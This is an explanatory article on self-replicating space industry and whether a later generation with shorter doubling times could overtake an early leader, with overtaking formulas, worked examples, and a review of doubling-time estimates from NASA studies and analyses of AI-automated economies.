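# Leapfrogging by later generations of self-replicating industry with shorter doubling times

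## Self-replicating industry and the claim that a latecomer could overtake

Self-replicating industry is a proposed form of production in which machines dig up raw materials, collect energy and build more machines like themselves, with little or no human labour on site. Engineers have studied it mostly for space, where sunlight and rock are plentiful and launching finished equipment is very expensive. Such an industry would grow exponentially, so whoever started first could get far ahead of anyone who started later with the same machines. A latecomer might still close the gap by leapfrogging, which means skipping the leader's technology and starting with newer machines that double in number much faster.

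All of this is still theory. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, noted that nobody had built a self-replicating factory or could tell how long that would take. All growth figures for such factories come from design studies, models or extrapolations from ordinary industry.

### Replicators, seeds and closure

A replicator is a machine, or a set of machines, that can build a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy. An example would be a 100-ton workshop on the Moon, with diggers, a furnace, machine tools, solar panels and assembly robots, that builds a second workshop from lunar soil and sunlight in one year. If every workshop builds another each year, there are four after two years and 1,024 after ten. Their total mass is then about 100,000 tons, although the owners paid to launch only the first 100. An ordinary solar panel factory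 would add the same number of panels every year. The number of workshops grows exponentially because they build more workshops, so each year's addition is proportional to the number that already exist.

The first 100 tons are the seed, the working stock from which growth starts. The mass in the example comes from the best-known design. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports a 1980 NASA summer study whose members proposed landing a 100-ton seed on the Moon and letting it grow into a factory that could copy itself. A seed can be much smaller than the mature replicator. In *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 10-ton unit grows to 100 tons before it makes its first copy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a seed that unpacks on the lunar surface and expands to a preset size, keeping a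 circular outline to minimize the distance materials travel inside it.

Whether any of this counts as real replication depends on where the parts come from. John von Neumann, the mathematician who first worked seriously on the problem, imagined a machine afloat in a "sea" of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape, picks out the parts it needs, assembles a duplicate and copies the tape into it. Freitas and Gilbreath observed that the weak point is the supply of sophisticated parts, which the machine doesn't have to make. In the extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot.

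Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a system can supply without imports. A small gap in closure matters little at first but eventually limits growth, because import needs rise with the number of workshops built each year. Suppose the lunar workshop has 95 per cent closure by mass and needs 5 tons of computer chips and precision bearings from Earth for each copy. In the tenth year, the industry would have to import 2,560 tons to build its 512 new workshops. If rockets can deliver only 50 tons a year, the industry can never add more than ten workshops a year, and its growth changes from exponential to linear early on.

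Designers can also postpone exponential growth until closure is complete. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) models a lunar industry that reaches full closure over several rounds of improved hardware. In one case, the industry reproduces as fast as it can throughout. In another, it stays near 100 tons until it reaches full closure and then grows exponentially, which reduces the mass that must be launched from Earth.

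A self-replicating factory need not copy itself exactly. Shubov counts a factory as doubled when its mass, energy output and machine output have all doubled, whatever its mix of equipment. Freitas and Gilbreath likewise allowed later factories to be improved or reorganised versions of the first. This matters for leapfrogging because a factory that can build something other than itself could build the seed of a different technology. A replicator generation is a class of replicating technology with its own characteristic doubling time, not a single cycle of copying. Macroscale factories, meaning automated industry made of ordinary mines, smelters and robots, would be one generation. Molecular manufacturing, in which nanoscale machinery would build products by placing molecules at chosen positions, would be another.

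Living replicators differ enormously in speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites floating duckweeds that double their biomass in under two days and a bacterium with a reported doubling time below ten minutes. The paper also points out that evolution cannot build infrastructure for faster replicators later on if doing so brings a large short-term disadvantage. People who plan an industry can choose to accept that disadvantage.

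### Replication time, doubling time and growth rate

Replication time is how long one replicator takes to build one copy of itself. Doubling time is how long the whole productive stock takes to double. The continuous growth rate, written *r*, is the proportional growth of the stock at each instant. If the stock starts at $N_0$ and *r* stays constant, then after a time *t*

$$N(t) = N_0 e^{rt}, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{r} \approx \frac{0.693}{r}.$$

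*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses US industrial statistics to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Its estimate of 0.59 a year recurs in this subject, and implies a doubling time of about 1.2 years ($\ln 2 / 0.59$). Because the rate compounds continuously, the economy would be 80 per cent larger after a year ($e^{0.59} \approx 1.80$). Misreading it as 59 per cent annual growth would give a doubling time of 1.5 years.

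| Continuous growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 5 years | 1.15-fold | 50 years |
| 0.59 | 1.2 years | 1.8-fold | 12 years |
| 0.95 | 9 months | 2.6-fold | 7 years |
| 8.3 | 1 month | 4,096-fold | 10 months |
| 36 | 1 week | 4.5 × 10¹⁵-fold | 10 weeks |

The 0.95 figure is also Binder's, for factories that run every hour of the week. The other rows are calculations, not forecasts. At the rate in the last row, a 100-ton seed would grow to about 15 per cent of the mass of the asteroid belt within a year, using Shubov's figure of 3 × 10¹⁸ tons for the belt, so such growth would very soon run into physical limits. The table still shows why the doubling time matters much more than the size of the seed. Shubov estimates that a first factory would need about 50 doublings to become an industry spread around the whole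 Sun. That would take 60 years at 1.2 years per doubling, or a little over four years at one month per doubling. Starting with a seed ten times heavier would remove between three and four doublings in either case.

Replication time equals doubling time only when each replicator builds one copy at a time and every copy starts work immediately. *Are self replicating machines feasible* gives a more general rule: if each machine produces *x* offspring per cycle, a single machine becomes $(1+x)^n$ machines after *n* cycles. With two offspring per cycle, the population passes 1,000 before the seventh cycle ends. A factory that takes a year to build two copies side by side therefore has a replication time of one year but a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

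An industry can also double more slowly than its fastest component. Binder estimates that a mass-produced humanoid robot would earn back its cost in about six weeks, but in his model the surrounding economy still takes roughly a year to double. The robots are useless without more mines, power stations and buildings, which grow more slowly. Estimating an industry's doubling time therefore requires knowing both how fast one machine can copy itself and what else must double along with it.

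### The head-start claim

The possibility of leapfrogging is an objection to an argument in *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future*, which JordanStone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 November 2025. The post is about who might come to control the resources of the Earth, the Solar System and then the galaxy. Its second stage is a race to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The collectors power asteroid mining, which supplies material for more collectors.

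After four years of this feedback, according to the post, the first mover has about 80 times its original collector area, and after five years about 150 times. A rival who starts then with the same technology needs that many times the first mover's original equipment to draw level. If the first mover spent $500 million, a rival who notices after four years must spend $40 billion, and by the same reasoning one who notices after five years must spend $75 billion. JordanStone adds that building and launching so many collectors might take so long that catching up becomes impossible.

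The reasoning behind this is sound for two industries that grow at the same constant rate $r$. If both start from seeds of the same size but one starts a time Δ earlier, it stays larger than the other by a factor of $e^{r\Delta}$. The follower cannot catch up by waiting or by matching the leader's effort, since both industries multiply by the same factor every year and the absolute gap keeps widening.

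The particular multiples deserve more caution. Eightyfold growth in four years means a doubling roughly every seven and a half months. At that pace, the total would reach about 240 times the original area after the fifth year, well above 150. Growth from 80 to 150 implies a doubling time closer to thirteen months, so growth in this scenario seems to slow down. If both sides later settled at the slower pace, an eightyfold lead would shrink to about twelvefold, even with no change in technology. Both figures are rounded, so this inference is tentative, but they should not be extrapolated to longer leads as if growth were exponential at a constant rate. JordanStone told commenters that most of the post's estimate of construction time, between 20 and 60 years for a full swarm, came from a reworked swarm model that was unfinished and unpublished. He said readers should take the estimate as a subjective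 opinion.

In the discussion under the post, JordanStone also confused build time with doubling time. He had started from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, which assumed that each collector takes five years to build, and called those five years "essentially the doubling time". But the post also reports that 99 per cent of the material in their plan is extracted in the last four years of a 31-year effort. At a steady exponential rate, growing a hundredfold in four years means doubling about every seven months. Both figures can be right if working collectors power the start of many new ones while earlier batches are still being built. A rival who cut the build time to a few weeks would have a faster industry, but the build time alone wouldn't be enough to calculate how much faster.

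Commenters on the post mostly disputed how long a lead the first mover would have, not the arithmetic of growth. One agreed that a year's delay would be decisive but concluded that no such delay would occur, since every faction with self-replicating industry would see what waiting costs. JordanStone replied that a weaker power might turn to space while stronger ones were still building up their economies on Earth, or might already own mining equipment in space. The post also suggests that a first mover could pass itself off as an ordinary asteroid miner, although its author gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and not for long. Another commenter doubted even that, because developing the missing technology would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, and an effort that size is hard to hide. The length of the lead matters because, with a doubling time of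 seven and a half months, a four-year lead amounts to a factor of 80 and a one-month lead to about 10 per cent.

### The leapfrog claim

The 80-fold figure assumes fixed technology, but the post does not assume this in general. It lists energy, technology level and replication rate as the main factors that decide a contest between rivals who compete without fighting. It also argues that a better swarm design could win by shading a rival's collectors from closer to the Sun, though this concerns claimed resources more than growth. Once the follower's replication rate exceeds the leader's, the ratio of leader to follower is no longer constant and starts to fall. The time until the two are equal depends on both doubling times and the size of the initial gap.

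Call the side that began first with macroscale factories the leader, and the side that begins later with something faster the follower. The leapfrog claim is then a conditional. The follower overtakes, in spite of the head start, if:

1. **Speed.** A replicator generation with a much shorter doubling time than macroscale factories is possible, and the advantage survives at industrial scale.
2. **Priority.** The follower has a working seed of that generation before the leader does.
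3. **Delay.** The leader switches to the new generation too late to keep its advantage.
4. **Room.** Enough matter, energy and usable orbits remain unclaimed for the follower's growth to be worth something.

The claim requires all four parts to hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Speed depends mostly on physics and engineering, whereas priority and delay depend on how organisations do research, copy one another and replace old equipment. The parts also interact. A given delay sets the leader back further if the new generation is faster, and a longer head start gives the leader more time to claim resources before the follower's growth has much effect. The following sections examine each part, beginning with a calculation of how long overtaking would take if the follower alone had the faster machines.

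## How long overtaking takes

Suppose the leader never changes technology and keeps copying macroscale factories, while the follower starts with a seed of a faster-doubling generation. The overtaking time runs from the follower's start until its stock equals the leader's. The overtaking times and delays below are original calculations from assumed inputs, not published estimates.

### The overtaking formula

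Let the follower's seed have mass $S$ and the leader's stock at that moment have mass $RS$. The leader's stock doubles every $T_1$ and the follower's every $T_2$, which is shorter. They are equal at the time $t$ when

$$R S \cdot 2^{t/T_1} = S \cdot 2^{t/T_2}.$$

The seed mass cancels. Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\log_2 R}{1/T_2 - 1/T_1}.$$

The numerator is how many doublings the follower is behind, and the denominator is how many doublings it gains on the leader each year.

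If a leader has 10¹² kg (a billion tons) of factories and a follower has a 1 kg seed, the follower is 39.9 doublings behind. Suppose the leader's stock doubles yearly, which is also the replication time that Freitas and Merkle list for the NASA lunar factory. If the follower's stock doubles weekly, it doubles about 52 times a year to the leader's one, and draws level after 39.9/51.2 = 0.78 years, or about nine months. With monthly doubling it needs 3.6 years, and with a six-month doubling time it needs 40 years. Later sections test the doubling times themselves.

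| Follower's doubling time | Leader 10³ times heavier | Leader 10⁶ times heavier | Leader 10¹² times heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 4.7 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 11 months | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 months | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 9 months | 30 years | 60 years | 120 years |

The longest times in the table aren't realistic. After 40 years of yearly doubling, the leader would have 10²⁴ kg, several times the mass of Mercury. It would have passed Shubov's figure for the whole asteroid belt after about 31 years, when the follower would still be about 300 times smaller. A new generation only twice as fast therefore can't overcome a lead this large before the material runs out. If the follower doubles weekly, it catches up when each side has about 1.7 × 10¹² kg, a tiny fraction of the belt.

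The follower catches up in output slightly before it catches up in mass, because a kilogram of faster machinery produces more. Its yearly output matches the leader's when its stock is only $T_2/T_1$ times the leader's. In the weekly case, output matches after eight months and mass after nine.

### Why the size of the lead matters so little

Each doubling of the leader's stock adds one doubling to the gap the follower must close. In the weekly case this delays overtaking by about seven days, so a tenfold larger stock adds only three and a half weeks. Halving $T_2$ roughly halves the whole overtaking time. The leader's doubling time has little effect when the follower is this fast. If the leader stopped growing, the follower would overtake it only five days sooner.

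A head start can also be measured in time. If both sides began with seeds of the same mass but the leader began a time Δ earlier, then $R = 2^{\Delta/T_1}$ and the formula becomes

$$t = \Delta \cdot \frac{T_2}{T_1 - T_2}.$$

If the leader doubles every year and the follower every week, the follower needs about a week to catch up for each year of the leader's head start. A follower that doubles every month needs about 33 days per year of head start, and one that doubles every six months needs a full year.

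This changes the cost of catching up in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, where a rival four years late needed 80 times the first mover's $500 million. If the same $500 million bought an equal mass of machines that double monthly, the rival would draw level in about seven months, even with the leader still doubling every seven and a half months. The commenter's conclusion that a year's delay would be decisive holds only among rivals with equally fast machines. The commenter had in mind a colony of 10⁹ kg with a one-month doubling time, able to take Mercury apart in about four years. Such a colony would grow by a factor of 4,096 in a year, but a follower with the same starting mass and a one-week doubling time would still catch up in three and a half months, long before Mercury was gone.

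A 1 kg seed may itself be the product of a long period of growth. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* describes a minimal molecular assembler, a robot arm with a controller, of about ten million atoms. If the atoms are carbon, it weighs roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ kg and needs 62 doublings to reach 1 kg. At one doubling a week, growing from that single machine to parity with the billion-ton leader takes two years, instead of nine months from a 1 kg seed. The newcomer can still close this gap, a factor of about 5 × 10³⁰, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the mass ratio. But the extra 15 months would matter a great deal to a leader trying to respond.

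The overtaking time also depends on when new machines start work. Freitas and Merkle compare replicators that start work only when complete with replicators whose finished parts go to work at once, as a lathe might in a half-built factory. The first kind doubles in each replication time, while the second grows by a factor of up to *e*, about 2.72. After 20 cycles, a single machine of the first kind would have become about a million, and one of the second kind up to several hundred million. Machines that must mature for a whole cycle before copying themselves, like the rabbits in Fibonacci's puzzle, multiply only about 1.6-fold per cycle. With a replication time of one month, the follower in the example would overtake after 3.6 years if machines start work when complete, 2.4 years if their parts start at once, and 5.4 years if they mature first.

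### The same formula in biology

Biologists use this formula for a faster-growing strain that displaces an established one. Garcia, Feldman and Regoes (2016), in *Investigating the Consequences of Interference between Multiple CD8+ T Cell Escape Mutations*, studied HIV mutations that let the virus escape an immune attack. If a mutant begins as a fraction $f_0$ of the virus population and has a growth advantage $\epsilon$, it reaches half of the population after

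$$\tau_{50} = \frac{1}{\epsilon} \ln\frac{1 - f_0}{f_0}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is $R$, the ratio of old strain to new, and $\epsilon$ is the difference between the two continuous growth rates. Replacing the rates with doubling times gives the overtaking formula. The equation assumes that each mutation spreads independently. Garcia and colleagues found that several beneficial mutations spreading at once slow one another down. The same could happen if several followers competed for the same asteroids.

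England's Omicron wave gives a rough check. Eales, de Oliveira Martins and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England*, used random swab surveys to estimate how common each variant was. On 7 December 2021 the Delta variant was about twelve times as common as Omicron, and by 14 December they were level. At Omicron's growth advantage on 3 December, 0.37 a day, a twelvefold gap closes in 6.7 days, close to the seven it took. The growth advantage and the dates come from the same swabs, so the test is weaker than it looks. *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* used other data and estimated that the ratio of Omicron to Delta grew 8.1-fold a week in the UK, which implies a similar time of a little over eight days.

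Eales and colleagues estimated that the advantage had fallen to 0.11 a day by 8 January. At that rate, the same gap would take more than three weeks to close. They suggest that Omicron at first spread among younger and more sociable people, so its early growth overstated how fast it could spread in the whole population. A new industry could likewise grow fastest while it is small and has the best sites to itself.

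### If the leader switches too

A leader that sees the new machines working would presumably want them as well. Suppose it starts its own new-generation seed after a delay $d$, counted from the follower's start. From then on both new stocks double every $T_2$, so the ratio between them stays fixed:

$$\frac{\text{follower's new stock}}{\text{leader's new stock}} = \frac{\text{follower's seed}}{\text{leader's seed}} \times 2^{d/T_2}.$$

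The break-even delay is the delay at which the two new stocks are equal:

$$d = T_2 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{leader's seed}}{\text{follower's seed}}\right).$$

The leader's old factories now matter only for the seed they can provide. The size of that seed depends on what the new generation is, and two cases mark the ends of the range.

**Bulk seed.** Suppose the old factories can make new-generation machines in quantity once someone has a working design. The leader could then start with 10⁹ kg of them against the follower's 1 kg. An industry of 10¹² kg that doubles every year makes that much in less than a day, if its factories can switch to the new product without loss. With weekly doubling, the follower needs about 30 weeks to reach 10⁹ kg, so the leader has about that long to respond. Continuing to divert all the old industry's output into new machines would extend this only to about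 34 weeks, because a steady inflow that compounds weekly soon has the same effect as a single seed equal to the old stock times $T_2/T_1$, here about 2 × 10¹⁰ kg.

A leader that judged the threat by comparing total stocks would see no reason to hurry until the break-even delay had passed. After ten weeks the follower has one ton of equipment. After 30 weeks it has about a million tons, but the leader still has more than a thousand times as much.

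**Equal seeds.** Old factories might not help make the first new machine. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a nanofactory, a factory visible to the eye in which many nanoscale fabricators work in parallel, because one fabricator alone can't build anything large. Phoenix claimed in the Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* that current engineering practice could supply every part of the design except the fabricator mechanism. If so, smelters and robots could provide casings and power supplies but not the part needed for growth to start. This is a designer's judgement about a machine nobody had built, so it shows only that the equal-seed case is plausible.

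If the first fabricator is as hard for the leader to make as for the follower, both start with equal seeds and the break-even delay is zero. With weekly doubling, a 10-week delay leaves the leader with 1/1,024 as much new capital as the follower, and the ratio holds for as long as both stocks double at the same pace. But a leader that could run a thousand copies of the laboratory process in parallel would start with a thousand times the follower's seed, enough to make up for a delay of about ten weeks.

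| Doubling time of new generation | Break-even delay with bulk seed (10⁹ kg against 1 kg) | Follower's lead in new capital after a 10-week delay, equal seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 30 weeks | 1,024-fold |
| 1 month | 2.5 years | 5-fold |
| 6 months | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

The leader is in serious trouble only if the new generation is very fast or the leader's old factories can't make the seed. With monthly doubling and bulk seeds, the leader has two and a half years to copy a machine it already knows works. Even with equal seeds, a leader that loses ten weeks at a six-month doubling time is only about 23 per cent behind.

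### Building now or waiting

A would-be follower that does not yet have a working new generation of machines must choose between building old-style factories that it expects to abandon and keeping its money until the better machines arrive.

Suppose the new generation is a time $D$ away, and the money that buys 1 kg of old factory today would buy 1 kg of new-generation seed then. Suppose also that each kilogram of old factory could then make $c$ kilograms of new seed. Building now yields $c \cdot 2^{D/T_1}$ kg of new seed, and waiting yields 1 kg. With yearly doubling and a five-year wait, the old stock grows 32-fold, so building now is better if $c$ is above about 3 per cent. If the new generation is only six months away, $c$ must exceed about 71 per cent. The old factories would also earn revenue and hold sites in the meantime, which further favours building now.

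Hall worked out a related rule for molecular machines. Suppose a small replicator of size $s$ must eventually build something much larger, of size $S_T$. If it first copies itself for $k$ generations and the whole population then turns to the task, the total time in generations is

$$k + \frac{S_T}{s \cdot 2^k}.$$

The total time is shortest when the old generation is copied until its combined size, $s \cdot 2^k$ for machines of size $s$ after $k$ doublings, reaches $\ln 2$, or 69 per cent, of the size of the task. In Hall's example, a simple assembler that copies itself in 28 hours must build a complex system of 2 × 10¹² atoms, which can replicate in two milliseconds. Working alone, the assembler would need more than 600 years. If it first copies itself for 17 generations, the resulting 131,072 assemblers finish the job 42 hours later, and the whole process takes 21 and a half days. Using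 only simple assemblers until they could make large products would take 69 days. The fastest plan is therefore to copy the old generation many times, but only until it can build the next one quickly.

Hall extended this to a series of designs, each 5.8 times more complex than the last and twice as fast to replicate. Each design copies itself for two generations and then builds one unit of its successor. The steps take about 100 hours, then 50, then 25, so the total time stays below a fixed limit however long the series is. (Hall puts the limit at a week and a half, although these terms add up to a little over eight days.) All the designs must be ready almost at once, and Hall concludes that design time rather than building time would limit progress.

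That conclusion leads to the main exception to building now. Old factories can do a follower more harm than good if they take engineers away from developing the new generation. A seed ten times larger makes up for only 3.3 weeks of lost research if the new stock doubles weekly, but for 20 months if it doubles every six months. The faster the new generation is expected to double, the more a follower should protect the research, building old factories only with people and money that the research can't use.

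Waiting is also better when early machines can't contribute to later ones. In a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues considered astronomers with a fixed budget for one computer. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a calculation that would take longer than 26 months on today's machine finishes sooner if they wait and buy a faster one. For a job of $N$ months, the best wait is $26 \ln(N/26)$ months. A 41-month job finishes about three months sooner if they wait a year and then compute for 26 months. This result depends on the computer bought today not building more computers. Old factories are similar when $c$ is close to zero, as in the equal-seed case, and their earnings can't pay for a larger seed. Interstellar travel raises a similar question, known as the wait calculation, which belongs in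 the discussion of unclaimed resources.

### What the model leaves out

All these results assume constant doubling times. When growth rates change, overtaking occurs once the accumulated difference between them equals the logarithm of the initial lead:

$$\int_0^t (r_2 - r_1)\,dt' = \ln R.$$

A follower that grows quickly only while it is small loses much of its advantage. If the follower with the 1 kg seed doubles weekly until it has 1,000 tons and monthly after that, it overtakes after 2.2 years instead of nine months.

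Growth can also stop being exponential. Freitas and Merkle report that replicators spreading over a planet's surface can grow exponentially for only a few generations, because after that only those at the edge have room to expand. Their number then rises roughly with the square of the elapsed time. Such limits can help or hurt the follower, depending on whether it or the leader reaches them first.

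Imports can have the same effect, as they did for the lunar workshop. JordanStone expected that a rare material, perhaps one needed for onboard computers or the argon for ion thrusters, would limit a swarm's growth more than the time it takes to build each collector would. A leader that controlled the supply of such a material could also cut the follower off.

The leader could also attack the follower. In JordanStone's projection, a first mover has about five times its rival's energy after some 36 years, and he suggests it could use the surplus to destroy the rival with lasers or kinetic missiles. In the weekly case, the follower stays smaller than the leader for nine months, and for most of that time it is less than a thousandth of the leader's size.

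## Doubling times estimated for large-scale automated factories

Most of the examples so far assumed a leader whose macroscale factories double every year. Members of NASA's 1980 summer study chose a replication time of one year for their lunar factory, and newer estimates for automated industry are mostly between several months and a few years. However, some of these figures are replication times, some are doubling times of whole economies, and others are the lengths of particular building programmes.

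### Factory designs for space

The slowest design is the starship in Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). It would land a 443-ton seed on a moon of a giant planet, where the seed would grow into a 346,000-ton factory over 500 years. The factory would then spend another 500 years building one new ship. Growth from 443 to 346,000 tons takes 9.6 doublings, or one every 52 years. (Freitas and Merkle list the replication time as 53.7 years.) Freitas chose the 500-year growth period as an input, then worked out how much equipment of each kind the seed needed to meet it.

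The schedule is long partly because the ship contains rare elements. The machines must dig about 110,000 kg of rock for each kilogram of ship, and Freitas thought a design based on more common elements could cut the mass or the replication time tenfold or more. Making electronics is also slow. At the production rates he assumed, robots that make chips need about 32 years to produce their own mass in chips, while robots that make ordinary parts need about a week to produce theirs. The seed doesn't have to build its own power supply at first, because the ship's reactors provide 412 MW and the initial equipment uses about 18 MW.

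Freitas and Gilbreath report a rough check on the one-year figure for the lunar factory. The team estimated that the equipment needed to make 100 tons of its own components in a working year would total between 63 and 146 tons. At that output, the equipment would need between eight and 17 months of work to make its own mass. That range includes one year, but the team called its numbers crude and meant the design only as a proof of principle. The one-year figure also counts only working time. The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, so the factory doubles every two calendar years. The extra time is probably for the two-week lunar night, when a solar-powered factory would stand idle.

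The team aimed for complete closure of materials and parts, although instructions could still come from Earth. Freitas and Merkle report that the designers removed many rare elements from the machines and included a chip plant with an estimated mass of seven tons. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had settled for 90 to 96 per cent closure.

The auxon, a machine proposed by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt, is a much smaller and faster design. In Freitas and Merkle's comparison of replicators, it weighs about 20 kg and replicates in 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 4.6 months. NASA's chip plant alone would weigh as much as 350 auxons. Unless someone can build a far smaller chip plant, the 4.6-month figure can only apply to auxons that get their chips from elsewhere or share the work among many specialised machines.

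*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with an incomplete seed, a set of machines that weighs about 7.7 tons and can't copy itself. Operators on Earth use it to build a second generation from poor lunar alloys, which make the equipment 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. Later generations improve, and the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 per cent in the third generation to 100 per cent in the sixth.

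The slower version of the plan lands 12 tons over about 20 years and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. It deliberately pauses production, so it shows little about how fast such an industry could grow. The faster version lands 41 tons and ends with as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. Growth from 7.7 to 40,000 tons is about 12 doublings, or one every 20 months over 20 years, though imported equipment contributes some of that growth. After that, Metzger and colleagues assumed that the industry would triple every year, which means doubling every seven and a half months.

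These rates depend on fast manufacturing. Commercial 3D printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kg of parts an hour, and at that speed each generation would take up to ten years to build the next. The two growth cases assume 0.5 kg an hour, and the paper suggests that casting could raise this to 1 kg. It also considers a limiting case in which the industry consists almost entirely of printers. According to the paper, a 300-kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time would produce its own mass in about three months, but those inputs give about six months.

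Metzger and colleagues concluded that the first nation to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead" over any that started second. But they left nanotechnology out of the study, so the conclusion applies only to rivals with similar machines.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's plan to take Mercury apart for solar collectors combines a five-year build time with a much shorter doubling time, because working collectors power the start of many others. Suppose each one supplies enough energy to begin $k$ new collectors a year, and these start work after a delay of $L$ years. Steady growth at rate $r$ then requires

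$$r = k e^{-rL}.$$

With a five-year delay, the plan's hundredfold growth in its last four years requires a $k$ of about 360, so each collector must supply enough energy to begin roughly one new collector a day. If the delay fell to one year and nothing else changed, the doubling time would fall from seven months to about two. This original calculation assumes steady growth, and growth in five-year bursts would give different numbers.

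### A whole economy that builds itself

Binder, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, started from the existing US economy instead of a factory design. Apart from full automation, he assumed no change in technology. The economy has 398 sectors, and three matrices, or tables of numbers, describe how they depend on one another:

- The input matrix $A$ gives the value of each product that a sector uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
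- The capital matrix $K$ gives the value of each product that a sector must have installed per dollar of yearly output, such as the machine tools in a car factory.
- The depreciation matrix $D$ gives the value of each product that a sector needs every year to replace worn-out capital, again per dollar of output.

If $x$ is the list of yearly outputs, then everything the economy makes goes into current production, replacement or new capacity:

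$$x = Ax + Dx + K\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

The fastest sustained growth occurs when all sectors grow together at one rate $g$, in fixed proportions $v$. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$(I - A - D)\,v = g\,K v,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is an eigenvalue problem, meaning that only certain values of $g$ have a solution. Under the conditions of the model, only one of these comes with a positive output for every sector, and that value is the maximum growth rate.

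For example, suppose a single industry uses up 40 cents of its own product for every dollar of output and needs 8 cents for replacements, which leaves 52 cents for expansion. If each extra dollar of yearly output requires one dollar of capital, the industry grows at a rate of 0.52 a year and doubles every 1.3 years. With 398 sectors, the calculation also gives the best mix of sectors, in which construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of the economy and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Binder estimates that today's economy would take several years to reach that mix and would grow at a different rate until then.

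He then subtracts what the simple calculation leaves out. With free labour and wartime-style operation, in which plants work day and night but stop for maintenance, the rate is 0.85 a year. It falls in three steps:

- Robots and computers replace the free labour, and the rate falls to 0.79. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four people, because it works nearly all the time. Computing equipment worth $425,000 replaces the thinking of about 130 people.
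- Poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels double the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, and the rate falls to 0.70.
- Construction lags bring it to 0.59, which is the doubling time of 1.2 years. Binder assumes that equipment waits one month on average before it starts work and buildings six months.

The lags have the same effect as the delay in the collector example. Capital that waits a time $L$ before it produces anything costs a growing economy $e^{gL}$ times as much, so faster growth makes waiting more expensive. Binder repeats the calculation until the growth rate he assumes matches the one he calculates. If every plant runs 168 hours a week, the same calculation gives a growth rate of 0.95 a year, or a doubling time of nine months.

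Some of these assumptions matter a great deal. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. An average lag of two years for buildings has almost the same effect. The choice of country matters less. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 industrial countries, using their normal working hours. Without Britain and Ireland, whose data he considered unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. But these countries use much the same technology, so the comparison can't show how well the result would hold on the Moon.

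People would also want to consume some of the economy's output, which in Binder's illustration lengthens the doubling times to 2.2 years for wartime-style operation and 1.2 years for round-the-clock running. A race would discourage consumption. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.80 a year but one reinvested only half its output, the other would be about twice as large after two years.

### The estimate for robot factories

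Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as rough, used simpler methods to estimate a doubling time of about one year. They began with US manufacturing, which has about two dollars of physical capital for every dollar of value it adds in a year, and so could pay for a second set of factories in about two years. Strictly, this is a payback time. The doubling time would be about 1.4 years if each new factory started work as soon as it was built. Davidson and Hadshar expected superhuman AI management to raise productivity two- to fourfold, which brought their estimate to a year or less.

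They also considered a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, enough to pay for another robot in five months. But doubling the robot population that quickly would require building new factories within weeks, and factories now take a year or two to build. Allowing for this, they put the doubling time at one to two years, then shortened it to about a year because AI would make designing and managing robot production cheaper. They gave this method less weight, and their appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

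The match with Binder's result is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both calculations use US government figures for industrial capital. Errors in those figures, or in treating a dollar of capital as interchangeable with a dollar of output, would affect both results.

Binder holds technology fixed, but Davidson and Hadshar also estimated how fast it might improve. From past cost trends in other industries, they expected the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. After five and a quarter years, the industry would be doubling about every six weeks. A leader on this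 path would be much harder to overtake than one whose factories always took a year to double. Davidson and Hadshar warn, though, that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold back the whole economy.

### What the different times measure

| Kind of time | Estimate | Time | Main assumption or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication time | Starship factory, 443-ton seed | 54 years | 500-year growth schedule; reactors from the ship |
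| Replication time | NASA lunar factory, 100 tons | 1 working year (2 calendar years) | Time chosen in advance; complete materials closure |
| Replication time | Auxon, 20 kg | 4.6 months | No room for a chip plant of NASA's design |
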